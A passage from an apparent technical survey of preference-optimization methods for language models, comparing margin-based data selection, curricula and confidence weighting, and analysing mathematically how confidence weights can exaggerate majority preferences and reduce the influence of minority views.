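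Dividing prompt complexity and the gap between the two responses into three levels each gives a grid of nine cells, and the model trains on one cell at a time. The best fixed orders start with simple prompts and clear gaps and move diagonally towards complex prompts and narrow gaps. In a self-paced version, the next cell is the one whose held-out loss fell most during the previous stage. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five random seeds.

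| Order | UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | OpenAssistant, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no stages | 28.6% | 24.2% |
| Nine stages, pairs assigned at random | 27.8% | 23.2% |
| Prompt complexity only | 29.3% | 24.8% |
| Quality gap only | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| Both, best fixed order | 35.1% | 30.5% |
| Both, self-paced | 35.6% | 30.8% |

The standard deviations are below 1 point, so the improvements from using both measures are unlikely to be due to chance. The random stages, which serve as a control, show that dividing training into stages does not help by itself. OpenAssistant's labels come from human rankings, so the benefit is not limited to AI labels. With a 70B model on UltraFeedback, the two-measure curriculum scored 45.8%, compared with 40.1% for DPO.

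These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that order hardly matters. The learning rate may explain the difference. Li and colleagues keep every pair and decay the learning rate along a cosine. If a single schedule covers all nine stages, the hardest pairs come when updates are smallest, so the order partly acts as a lower weight on those pairs. Gao and colleagues had already removed the hard pairs when they compared sorted and shuffled order. A curriculum with a constant learning rate would help separate the effect of order from that of the learning rate, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

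Their theoretical argument is weaker than their results. They claim that close pairs make training noisy because DPO's factor $1-p$ swings between values near 0 and 1 when margins are close to zero. But the factor stays between 0.45 and 0.55 for margins between −0.2 and 0.2.

The quality gap also cannot reveal a wrong label, because it does not depend on which response GPT-4 scored higher. In pair D, "42" is clearly better than "41", so the gap is wide, and the curriculum would put the mislabeled pair in an early stage and train the model on the wrong sum. Li and colleagues report that flipping 20% of labels lowered the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point scale, by 0.30 with the curriculum and 0.47 with DPO. They attribute the smaller drop to natural noise filtering, but the curriculum does not filter out any pairs.

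### Three ways to treat small margins

Researchers disagree about whether pairs with small margins are the most or least useful. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margins. They compute the margins with an 8B model that has already had preference training, then train a different model on the selected pairs. They reason that DPO's gradient factor is largest, at one half, when the margin is zero, provided no margin is negative.

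But their rule does not make that exception. It ranks pairs by signed margin, starting with those where the selecting model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. If the model scores the rejected response higher in more than 10% of pairs, every selected pair has a negative margin. Qi and colleagues do not report how many pairs have one.

They trained an 8B model with DPO on four datasets. On all four, training on the selected pairs gave a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than training on a random 10%, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Relative to training on all the data, the change ranged from −0.03 to 2.4 points. Each result is a single score, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any one difference.

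An experiment with reward models suggests that the most contradicted pairs are harmful. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, keeping the 5% of pairs with the smallest margins gave 62.8% accuracy on RewardBench. Keeping 10% gave 70.6%, and keeping everything gave 70.1%. The low score is probably not due to a lack of data, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 7,700 pairs from another dataset, Skywork, were enough for 75.9%.

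Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, keep large margins instead. They argue that random errors in the labels make preferences look weaker than they are, and that selecting clear pairs compensates for this. Their method, BeeS, combines two margins for each pair. One is the implicit margin from a 3B model trained on 2,000 random pairs, and the other is the difference between the scores that an external reward model gives to the two responses. BeeS converts each margin to a probability that the label is right and combines them as

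$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.7 combine to give 0.84, while 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69, so a pair needs some support from both sources to rank highly.

Deng and colleagues also compared pairs with large, near-zero and strongly negative margins. They trained a 3B model on 2,000 pairs of each kind and used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Pairs kept | Reddit summaries | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback |
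|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Implicit margin, largest | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
| External margin, largest | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| External margin, near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| External margin, most negative | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
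| BeeS | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| All pairs | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Pairs with near-zero margins did worse than randomly selected pairs in all six cases, and pairs with strongly negative margins did much worse. Pairs with large margins usually did best, but on Reddit summaries, pairs with large implicit margins did worse than both near-zero-margin pairs and randomly selected ones. BeeS was the only selection rule that worked well on all three datasets.

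Pang and colleagues keep the small-margin pairs but train on them differently. They define the margin as the gap between the ratings that language models gave the two responses when the dataset was built. Their method, MixDPO, first uses DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, in order from largest gap to smallest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with smaller gaps, which raises the probability of the recorded winner and ignores the loser. This is meant to avoid a known problem in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses when they are very similar.

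With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (14.4% against 9.4%) but a lower score on Arena-Hard (16.6% against 20.4%). With Mistral-7B, it scored 7.7% on AlpacaEval 2 against DPO's 5.1%, and the Arena-Hard scores were nearly the same. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, so that about half of the pairs went to supervised fine-tuning, cut Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score to 3.8%. Either the comparisons in moderately close pairs are useful, or a long final stage of fine-tuning undoes some of the effect of DPO.

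### What could explain the conflict

MixDPO conflicts with BeeS less than it seems to, because it learns from the winning responses in close pairs but discards the comparison between winner and loser that DPO would use. Pang and colleagues also compared DPO itself across three sets of 5,000 pairs with different rating gaps and found that it did worse on close pairs.

Qi and colleagues' rule conflicts with the other selection methods. Selective DPO ranks pairs by held-out loss, which is almost the same as ranking them by signed implicit margin, because the DPO loss falls as the margin rises. Qi and colleagues keep the pairs at the end of the ranking that Selective DPO drops.

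| | Qi and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the margin or loss | an aligned 8B model | a 3B model trained on 2,000 pairs, and a reward model | models trained on half of the dataset |
| Pairs kept | smallest 10% of margins | about 10% with large margins | lowest 50% of losses |
| Size of the model trained with DPO | 8B | 3B to 14B | 3B to 14B |
| UltraFeedback included | yes | yes | yes |

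All three papers use UltraFeedback, so the choice of dataset cannot be the whole explanation. On that dataset, Qi and colleagues' pairs beat random selection by 0.9 points, while Deng and colleagues' pairs with the most negative implicit margins did 46 points worse than random selection. The two studies used different benchmarks, but that is unlikely to reverse such a large difference.

Model size may explain part of Qi and colleagues' result. Deng and colleagues found that, compared with training on the full dataset, BeeS raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points with Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.2 with the 14B version. They also tested a rule that keeps pairs whose two responses have similar scores on a perplexity-based measure. Compared with random selection, this rule gained 5.5 and 3.4 points on 8B models that already followed instructions well, and 1.6 and −0.5 points on less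 trained 8B models. Both patterns fit Gao and colleagues' finding that more capable models can use harder pairs. But BeeS beat the similarity rule in all four cases, so model size does not fully explain Qi and colleagues' result.

The source of the margin is a more likely explanation. A model trained on 2,000 pairs can contradict a label because it has learned a crude pattern, such as preferring a certain style. A thoroughly trained model makes fewer such mistakes. If it agrees with nearly all the labels, the smallest 10% of its margins will include many close but correctly labelled pairs. On the Reddit summaries, large external margins worked more than twice as well as large implicit ones, so the source can matter a lot.

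Deng and colleagues compared the largest and the most negative implicit margins, but only with their own lightly trained model. None of these papers repeats the comparison with a thoroughly trained model, so this explanation remains untested. Qi and colleagues include a baseline that prefers large margins. It did slightly better than random selection for training reward models, but with DPO its length-controlled win rate was never higher than random selection's. They attribute the baseline to Gao and colleagues but describe it in terms of policy margins and reward-model uncertainty instead of held-out loss, so it is unclear which rule they ran.

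Deng and colleagues' training curves also suggest that hard pairs don't always exceed a model's capacity. When the model trained only on pairs with strongly negative margins, its loss fell as fast as on pairs with large positive ones. It easily learned the labels that the margins contradicted, and became worse as a result. The loss stayed high only on pairs with margins near zero. A pair can therefore be hard because the model can't learn the distinction, or because the distinction conflicts with the rest of the data.

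### Large margins on doubtful labels

A large margin does not guarantee a good label either. β-DPO (2024) uses implicit reward margins to adjust $\beta$ during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that β-DPO is meant to adapt $\beta$ to the quality of each pair but sets it from the margins of a whole batch, so a pair's $\beta$ depends on which other pairs are in the batch. In a batch of the five example pairs, the margins of A and B (2.9 each) cancel those of D and E (−2.9 each). The average is 0, and all five pairs get the same $\beta$.

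Lee and colleagues instead set $\beta$ for each pair. Their method estimates how the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's would change if the model had trained with a slightly larger or smaller $\beta$. At each step, the pair gets a larger or smaller $\beta$, depending on which would separate the two responses better. Its $\beta$ therefore no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

Even calculating a separate $\beta$ for each pair doesn't show whether its label is right, because the calculation uses only the model's own probabilities and the recorded winner. Pair B has a margin of 2.9 although four annotators in ten prefer the other condolence note. Deng and colleagues found similar cases in UltraFeedback. Some pairs had large positive implicit margins from the small model but strongly negative external margins, because the reward model scored the recorded loser much higher.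 Either at least one model is wrong about such a pair, or the pair is contested.

### The five pairs in order of loss

Suppose the preference probabilities used so far come from models that have not trained on these pairs. The loss is then $-\log p$.

| Pair | v | Loss | Keeping the easiest 50% | Keeping the two smallest signed margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Canberra) | 1.0 | 0.05 | kept | dropped |
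| B (condolence) | 0.6 | 0.05 | kept | dropped |
| C (Swahili) | 1.0 | 0.69 | at the cutoff | dropped |
| D (wrong sum) | 0.1 | 3.0 | dropped | kept |
| E (family duty) | 0.3 | 3.0 | dropped | kept |

A 50% cut removes D and E. It also removes C, whose loss is exactly the median, because Gao and colleagues count a pair as difficult if its loss equals the cutoff. The cut therefore removes a correct fact and a sincere minority view along with one wrong label. It keeps B, the most contested of the five pairs, because the models are confident about it.

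Reversing the hardest 40% instead would change D and E. That would correct the sum and replace the minority's answer on family duty with the majority's.

Scoring the pairs with a better model would solve the problem for C but not for E. A model that had learned the Swahili word would give C a low loss. But if most of the other pairs on family advice favour the majority's answer, a model that learns from them more accurately will still predict that answer and give E a high loss.

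## How confidence weights can reinforce existing biases

Several of the methods described so far use the model being trained to set each label's weight. These weights affect how the model is updated, and the updated model then sets the next weights. So on a contested question, labels for the answer the model already favours can gain weight at each step, while labels for the other answer lose it.

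### The feedback for one pair

Suppose many annotators judge the same two responses, a share $v$ of them prefers response 1, and the model trains on one vote at a time. The model's preference probability for response 1 is $p$, whichever response a vote favours. Under DPO, a vote for response 1 pushes the margin up by $1-p$, and a vote for response 2 pushes it down by $p$. The average push is $v-p$, so training settles at $p=v$.

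Now suppose the trainer weights each vote by the probability that the model currently gives to it, raised to a power $\gamma$, and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The average push becomes

$$v\,p^{\gamma}(1-p)-(1-v)(1-p)^{\gamma}\,p$$

Setting this to zero and rearranging gives

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1-\gamma}=\frac{v}{1-v},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\frac{\text{logit}(v)}{1-\gamma}$$

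With $v=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the model learns a probability of 0.84 that response 1 is preferred, whereas DPO would stop at 0.70. At 0.70, votes for response 1 have a weight of 0.84 and votes for response 2 have a weight of 0.55, so the margin keeps rising. When it stops rising, the minority still casts 30% of the votes but has only about 16% of the total weight.

The opposite rule uses $(1-p)^\gamma$, which gives more weight to votes that contradict the model. It gives $\text{logit}(p)=\text{logit}(v)/(1+\gamma)$, so with $\gamma=1$ the model learns 0.60 when the majority's share is 0.70. An outside weight that ignores which response won, such as WPO's, multiplies both terms by the same number and leaves the result at 0.70.

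| Weight on each vote | v = 0.6 | v = 0.7 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, or one that ignores the winner | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| probability of the vote, γ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| probability of the vote, γ = 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| probability of the vote, γ = 1 | rises towards 1 | rises towards 1 | rises towards 1 |
| 1 minus that probability, γ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

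With mild weights ($\gamma$ below 1), the model ends up exaggerating the majority for response 1 wherever it starts, even if it first leans strongly towards response 2. With stronger weights ($\gamma=2$), the average push is $p(1-p)(p-(1-v))$, so the outcome depends on the starting point. For $v=0.7$, a model that starts above 0.30 moves towards 1, and one that starts below 0.30 moves towards 0, even though 70% of the votes favour response 1. Strong weights can therefore lock in a bias that the model already had.

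FocalPO weights examples by $p^\gamma$ but lets the gradient pass through the weight, which slightly changes the probability the model converges to. At the published setting of $\gamma=0.05$, if 70% of labels favor one response, the model converges to a probability of about 0.72 for it, so the distortion is small.

Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, proved a general version of the result for a family of losses called α-loss. With $\alpha=1/(1-\gamma)$, α-loss has the same gradient as log loss weighted by $p^\gamma$, with the weight treated as a constant. The predictions that minimize α-loss are the true probabilities raised to the power $\alpha$ and rescaled to add up to 1, so they match the true probabilities only at $\alpha=1$. Sypherd and colleagues suggest values above 1 for data with flipped labels and below 1 for data with rare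 classes. In most of their applications, the best value lies between 0.8 and 8. At $\alpha=8$, a share of 70% becomes 99.9%. This does no harm if each image has one correct class, but it misrepresents the split of opinion on a question where people sincerely differ.

Sharpening can be correct. If annotators accidentally reverse 10% of their votes, a true 75–25 split appears in the data as 70–30, and a weight with $\gamma=0.23$ restores the true split. But the same weight would turn a sincere 70–30 split into 75–25.

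### Limits of the calculation

The calculation assumes many independent votes on one pair. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the feedback has to come from labels on similar pairs. For example, labels on other questions about family duty change the model's prediction for pair E. All pairs also share the model's parameters, and training may stop long before $p$ settles. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the distortion better than its size.

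The preference probability doesn't measure how often the model writes each response. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO vastly overrepresent the majority preference even without extra weights. With $\beta=0.1$ and $v=0.7$, DPO settles where the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is about 4,800 times its value under the reference model. With confidence weights at $\gamma=0.5$, the factor is about 23 million. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how strong optimization can concentrate a model's output on a few highly rewarded responses, which is called preference collapse.

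Supervised fine-tuning has a similar mechanism when a trainer weights each token by the model's own probability for it. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) shows that when the model gives a token a very low probability, the training target is almost the same as the model's existing prediction, so the model learns almost nothing from that token. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared losses of this kind with the usual one on 27 benchmarks. These losses did better where the model was already strong and worse where it was weak, so weighting by the model's predictions helps only if those predictions are good.

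### Adaptive-DPO and minority tastes in images

*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adaptive-DPO, which trains text-to-image models and deliberately reduces the influence of minority labels. Zhang and colleagues count a label as a minority sample if it departs from the majority's choice, whether through carelessness or personal taste. One of their prompts asks for a human girl who used to be a cat. When they showed the two images for this prompt to 25 people, 18 preferred the one the dataset records as the loser. The recorded winner therefore had 28% support, almost the same as in pair E.

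The method compares the current model with running averages of its earlier versions. For copy number $i$ of $M$, let $\ell_i$ be the implicit reward margin before multiplication by $\beta$. The method computes two quantities for each pair:

$$c=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho\,\ell_i),\qquad s=\text{variance of }\ell_1,\dots,\ell_M$$

Here $\rho$ is a scaling constant. The paper calls $c$ "intra-annotator confidence" and $s$ "inter-annotator stability", but the "annotators" are copies of the model. The names are also misleading because $c$ is high when the copies contradict the label, and $s$ is high when they differ from one another. The outside weight is

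$$w=\frac{1}{1+k\,s\,c}$$

where $k$ is 10 for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1 for the larger SDXL. The method also requires a larger margin on pairs for which $s\,c$ is small, which strengthens their influence.

Suppose $c$ equals $1-p$ for the five example pairs, $s$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 10. A and B then get a weight of 0.80, C gets 0.29, and D and E get 0.17. As with other weights based on the model's predictions, the wrong sum and the sincere minority view are down-weighted by the same amount.

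A label keeps most of its weight, though, if the copies' predictions consistently contradict it. With $s=0.01$, D and E have weights of 0.91, because the product $s\,c$ is small whenever either measure is close to zero. The feedback should therefore fade if the copies converge during training.

They trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of 959,000 image preferences, and also reversed some labels at random. The table shows scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored −0.15 before preference training.

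| Labels reversed | DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO with 30% of labels reversed scored higher than DPO with the original labels. Most of its gain came from the weights, since it still scored 0.41 on the original data without the added margin. With SDXL, the gain was smaller (from 0.87 to 0.95), and robust DPO reached 0.93.

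These experiments do not show whether people with minority tastes were worse off; that harm is inferred from the weighting rule. All four automatic measures in the paper are learned scorers, which probably give higher scores to outputs that suit common tastes. A model that stops serving a minority could therefore score higher. Zhang and colleagues do intend minority preferences to lose influence, and describe their goal as "rectifying the negative influence of minority preferences".

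They also argue that sincere disagreement matters less for text, where criteria such as length and accuracy are relatively simple. The human votes in *Diverging Preferences* contradict this, because length and level of detail were the most common cause of disagreement there.

### Confidence that comes from bias

A high preference probability may also be unrelated to the quality of the responses. Language models that judge pairs often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) corrects for this by running the judge twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averaging the two probabilities it gives each response. It then uses the entropy of the average as the measure of uncertainty.

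Suppose a judge gives a response a 0.95 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, for an average of 0.55. A weight of the form used in CW-PO would be 0.90 if computed from the first order alone but 0.10 if computed from the average, so most of the judge's apparent certainty came from the order.

With Qwen2.5-14B, the correction raised the AUROC for distinguishing correct judgments from incorrect ones on MT-Bench, a benchmark with human preferences, from 0.704 to 0.777. With Llama-3.1-70B, the AUROC rose only from 0.741 to 0.744. On a safety dataset, it fell from 0.671 to 0.648 with Qwen2.5-7B. Badshah and colleagues tested the correction for judging responses but not for weighting training pairs.

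Averaging over orders cannot remove a bias that is the same in both orders, such as a preference for longer responses. It also has no effect on DPO's implicit margins or ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, because both methods score each response separately.

Confidence can also be biased by culture and identity. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on culturally specific factual questions and found that most were right only 20% to 50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence. In *Calibrated?* (2026), adding a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions lowered most models' accuracy and made their confidence less reliable. Confidence also tended to fall. If the same happened with preference pairs, a weight that rises with confidence would give less influence to pairs that mention a person's sexual orientation or religion.

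*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) found that a model was less confident answering questions about cultural values in Arabic than in English. The paper suggests that low confidence could help flag answers that rest on little evidence, but warns that confidence does not measure agreement among people.

*MixDPO* (2026), which is unrelated to Pang and colleagues' method of the same name, provides more direct evidence from preference training. It measured the preference margins of a DPO-trained 1B model on two datasets with information about annotators. Education groups with few annotators tended to have lower margins than average. Weights that rise with the margin would reduce these groups' influence further, though the paper did not test such weights.

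### The choice of model

The weights also depend on which model supplies them. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) gave 32 open models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They used 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as age, the number of people and whether the car has to swerve. They computed binary entropy from the probabilities of the two choices and measured confidence as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred choice.

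Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident and most Llama models were not, whatever the dilemma was about. If one model gives its choice a probability of 0.95 and another gives the same choice 0.60, a CW-PO-style weight is 0.9 for the first model and 0.2 for the second.

A trainer could rescale each model's weights to the same average, but the weights still would not show which questions divide people. People strongly prefer to save the larger group and are much less certain about whether the car should swerve. Most models are about equally confident on both kinds of question, so their rescaled weights would also be nearly equal.

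Kwon and colleagues also changed the models' uncertainty without giving them new information. They randomly disabled 10% of the attention weights, which control how a model combines information from different tokens, while the models answered. The overall preferences of 24 of the 32 models moved closer to those in a large human survey. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to lower overconfidence, but the average uncertainty about individual scenarios hardly changed. Instead, the entropy of each model's choices pooled over all scenarios rose. One possible explanation is that disabling the weights reduced another form of position bias, a tendency to choose the first or the second option.

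### Whose feedback shapes the model

Uncertainty weights are one of several design choices that can change whose preferences a model learns. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. On average, about three people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

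The researchers first trained separate models on feedback from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. They repeated this with seven base models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the outputs. Training on liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on white participants' ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's.

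This experiment by Ali and colleagues shows only that the groups' feedback has different effects, although they present their work as a study of which group's preferences dominate. To find that out, they would have to train one model on mixed feedback and compare it with each group's preferences.

Another experiment combined all groups and compared five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows the change in toxicity relative to a model without this training.

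| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The unanimous condition probably did badly in part because it left so little data. The comparison between averaging and majority vote is more informative because both produce one label per response, and averaging reduced toxicity by almost 50% more than majority vote did. This suggests majority aggregation discards useful information. But lower toxicity does not show that the model represents minority views better, and the experiment did not include weights based on model confidence.

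### Weights that protect a group's preferences

Weights can also favour what distinguishes a group. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train a separate reward model for each of seven countries, using conversations and ratings from the PRISM dataset. They compare each country's preferences with the predictions of a general reward model:

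1. Remove pairs for which the general model already agrees with the country's choice. Training then concentrates on what is distinctive about the country.
2. Weight the remaining pairs by how strongly the general model disagrees. If it gives the country's choice a probability $q$, the basic weight is $q/(1-q)$, up to a maximum of 1.

A mild disagreement with $q=0.4$ gets a weight of 0.67, but a strong one with $q=0.05$ gets only 0.05. Oh and colleagues argue that mild disagreements are more likely to reflect real cultural differences, while strong ones may be errors or extreme views. If the general model gave the example pairs their usual probabilities, the method would remove A and B and give D and E almost no weight.

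The table shows accuracy with OpenAssistant's reward model, averaged over the seven countries. The country-specific pairs are those for which the general model contradicts the country's choice.

| Training | All pairs | Country-specific pairs |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no further training | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Weights without filtering | 61.1% | 18.2% |
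| Filtering without weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The weights alone lowered accuracy on country-specific pairs in all seven countries. Based on the averages, accuracy on the other pairs rose from about 87% to 92%. The formula predicts that preferences that differ from the general model's will lose influence, and these results show that loss. Oh and colleagues consider it desirable because it keeps a country's model from adopting extreme preferences, but they did not ask people in those countries whether the results served them better.

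Combining filtering with confidence weighting protected the distinctive preferences. Without tuning, the combination was more accurate than equal weighting on both measures, though only slightly on all pairs. Tuning it for higher overall accuracy removed most of this protection. With another reward model, Tülu 3, the untuned combination was less accurate on all pairs (61.4%) than equal weighting (62.9%) or confidence weighting without filtering (63.0%).

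Treating each country as one group can also hide minorities within it, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. In Ali and colleagues' data, people of the same gender, ethnicity or political orientation often gave different ratings too.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each response's reward with others under the same group's preferences, without changing the weights of examples. It therefore does not compare a small group's rewards with those of a larger one.

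### Taking weights from a separate model

A frozen model breaks the loop because training does not change its weights. But its own bias remains. If a separate model gives response 1 a probability $q$ and the trainer weights votes by their probability to the power $\gamma$, training settles at

$$\text{logit}(p)=\text{logit}(v)+\gamma\,\text{logit}(q)$$

The next table applies this to the example pairs with split votes, using $\gamma=0.5$ and the usual probabilities as $q$. All values are for the recorded winner.

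| Pair | Vote share | Result with weights from the model in training | Result with weights from a frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (condolence) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| D (wrong sum) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| E (family duty) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The frozen model distorts B and E more than the feedback loop does because it starts out badly overconfident about them. For D, both sources of weights help by moving the model away from the wrong sum.

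CW-PO, which also relabels the pairs, takes its confidence weights from a frozen model, but its experiments did not measure the effect on minority preferences. Oh and colleagues measured this effect and found that confidence weights from a frozen model reduced accuracy on country-specific pairs. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that one reward model's accuracy on a test of social bias differed significantly between demographic groups. A separate model can therefore make more errors about some groups than others.

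### Limiting the weights

A trainer can also keep all weights within a narrow range. If the weights lie between 0.5 and 1, the model can learn odds at most twice those in the votes, so a share of 0.70 can rise to at most 0.82. With $\gamma=1$, a minimum weight of 0.5 stops the model at 0.79, whereas without the minimum it would keep moving towards 1. The limit applies whether the weights come from the model being trained or from another model.

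*PriFT* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that sets a minimum weight for each token, and another that keeps the trained model close to a fixed reference model. Both learn from example responses instead of preference pairs. For preference pairs, Huang and colleagues found that mild weighting worked better than strong weighting, but they derived the weights from votes and measured general response quality. The protection that a minimum weight would give to minority preferences has so far been calculated but not tested.

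### Auditing the total weight

The trainer can detect a loss of influence before training ends by comparing each topic and annotator group's share of the total weight with its share of the labels. In the 70–30 example with $\gamma=0.5$, the average weight on the question is 0.76 once training settles. A topic-level audit would show this reduction but not the fall in the minority's share of the weight from 30% to 16%, so the audit also has to separate labels by which response won.

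Auditing the gradients instead could be misleading, because the total gradients from the two sides cancel at the resting point by definition, however far $p$ is from the vote share.

Ali and colleagues recommend regular audits of which groups dominate the data and how design choices suppress minority voices, but they do not test such an audit. *MixDPO* reports margins by education group, and Oh and colleagues report accuracy by country. Both measures are useful in an audit, but neither paper compares groups' shares of the total weight. That comparison also requires information about annotators, which datasets such as UltraFeedback lack.

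### Checking a sample with human votes

A trainer can test whether high weights reflect agreement among people by collecting new human votes on a sample of pairs. Suppose the trainer collects one vote on each of 400 pairs where the model gives its choice a probability of about 0.95. If only 70% of the votes match the model's choice, the gap of about 25 percentage points is far larger than the standard error of 2.3 points, so the model is clearly overconfident.

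A second human vote on each pair, as in the earlier test, helps explain why a confident model disagrees with some of the labels. If people split 70–30 on every pair, the two votes will agree 58% of the time, and the trainer should stop treating the model's confidence as a sign that people agree. If people agree and the model is wrong about 30% of the pairs, the two votes will always match, and the model needs better information.

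Badshah and colleagues used 1,000 human-labelled pairs to choose an uncertainty threshold for accepting a model's judgments, with a target error rate of 10%. With Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the method accepted about half of the judgments, with an error rate of 9.8%. A trainer could use such a threshold to decide which pairs need human votes, but Badshah and colleagues did not train a model this way.

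Their guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over all accepted pairs. An error rate of 6% on nine tenths of the pairs and 46% on the rest averages 10%. If the rest all concern one community, the average will not show the problem, so the sample needs enough votes from each topic and group to check their error rates separately.
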